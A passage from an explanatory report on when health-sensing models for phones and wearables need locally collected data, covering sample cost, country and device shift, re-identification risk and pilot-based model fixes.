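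Such samples are expensive. *American Life in Realtime* (2023) describes a registry of health data designed to make such research more equitable. The project began with a four-year grant of $1.2 million, according to Evidation (2020), a company that helped set it up. Even a balanced sample consists of volunteers, so some bias may persist within each group.

The case for collecting local data is strongest when the same signal means something different in each place. For example, data from Americans cannot show how Mongolian students' phone use relates to their mood, however many Americans are included. Training on data from other countries or device makers also leaves some error that only data from the new country or maker can reduce. In *FairTune*, local adaptation cut heart-rate errors by about half or more. But a small local sample may not be enough to train a model. In the eight-country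 phone data, activity models trained on Italy's large sample usually outperformed those trained on data from the user's own country.

Local collection also means that every site has to pay for its own data, and privacy rules may prevent the sites from pooling it. People can still be identified from their data after their names are removed. Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 50 days of daily features from each GLOBEM participant, and it matched new days to the right one of 705 person-years 46% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. They release only calculated features, and only to researchers with approved access. Panchumarthi and colleagues favour sharing the pretrained model instead, so that each hospital can adapt it without sending patient data elsewhere.

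A pilot with a few hundred local people can help a team choose how to improve the model. If the model ranks people well but its probabilities are wrong, recalibration may be enough. If it fails mainly for groups that were rare in the training data, the team should spend its money on recruiting more of them. If it fails even for groups that were common in the training data, the sensor or the way the signal relates to health has probably changed, and the team needs labelled data from that place and device.
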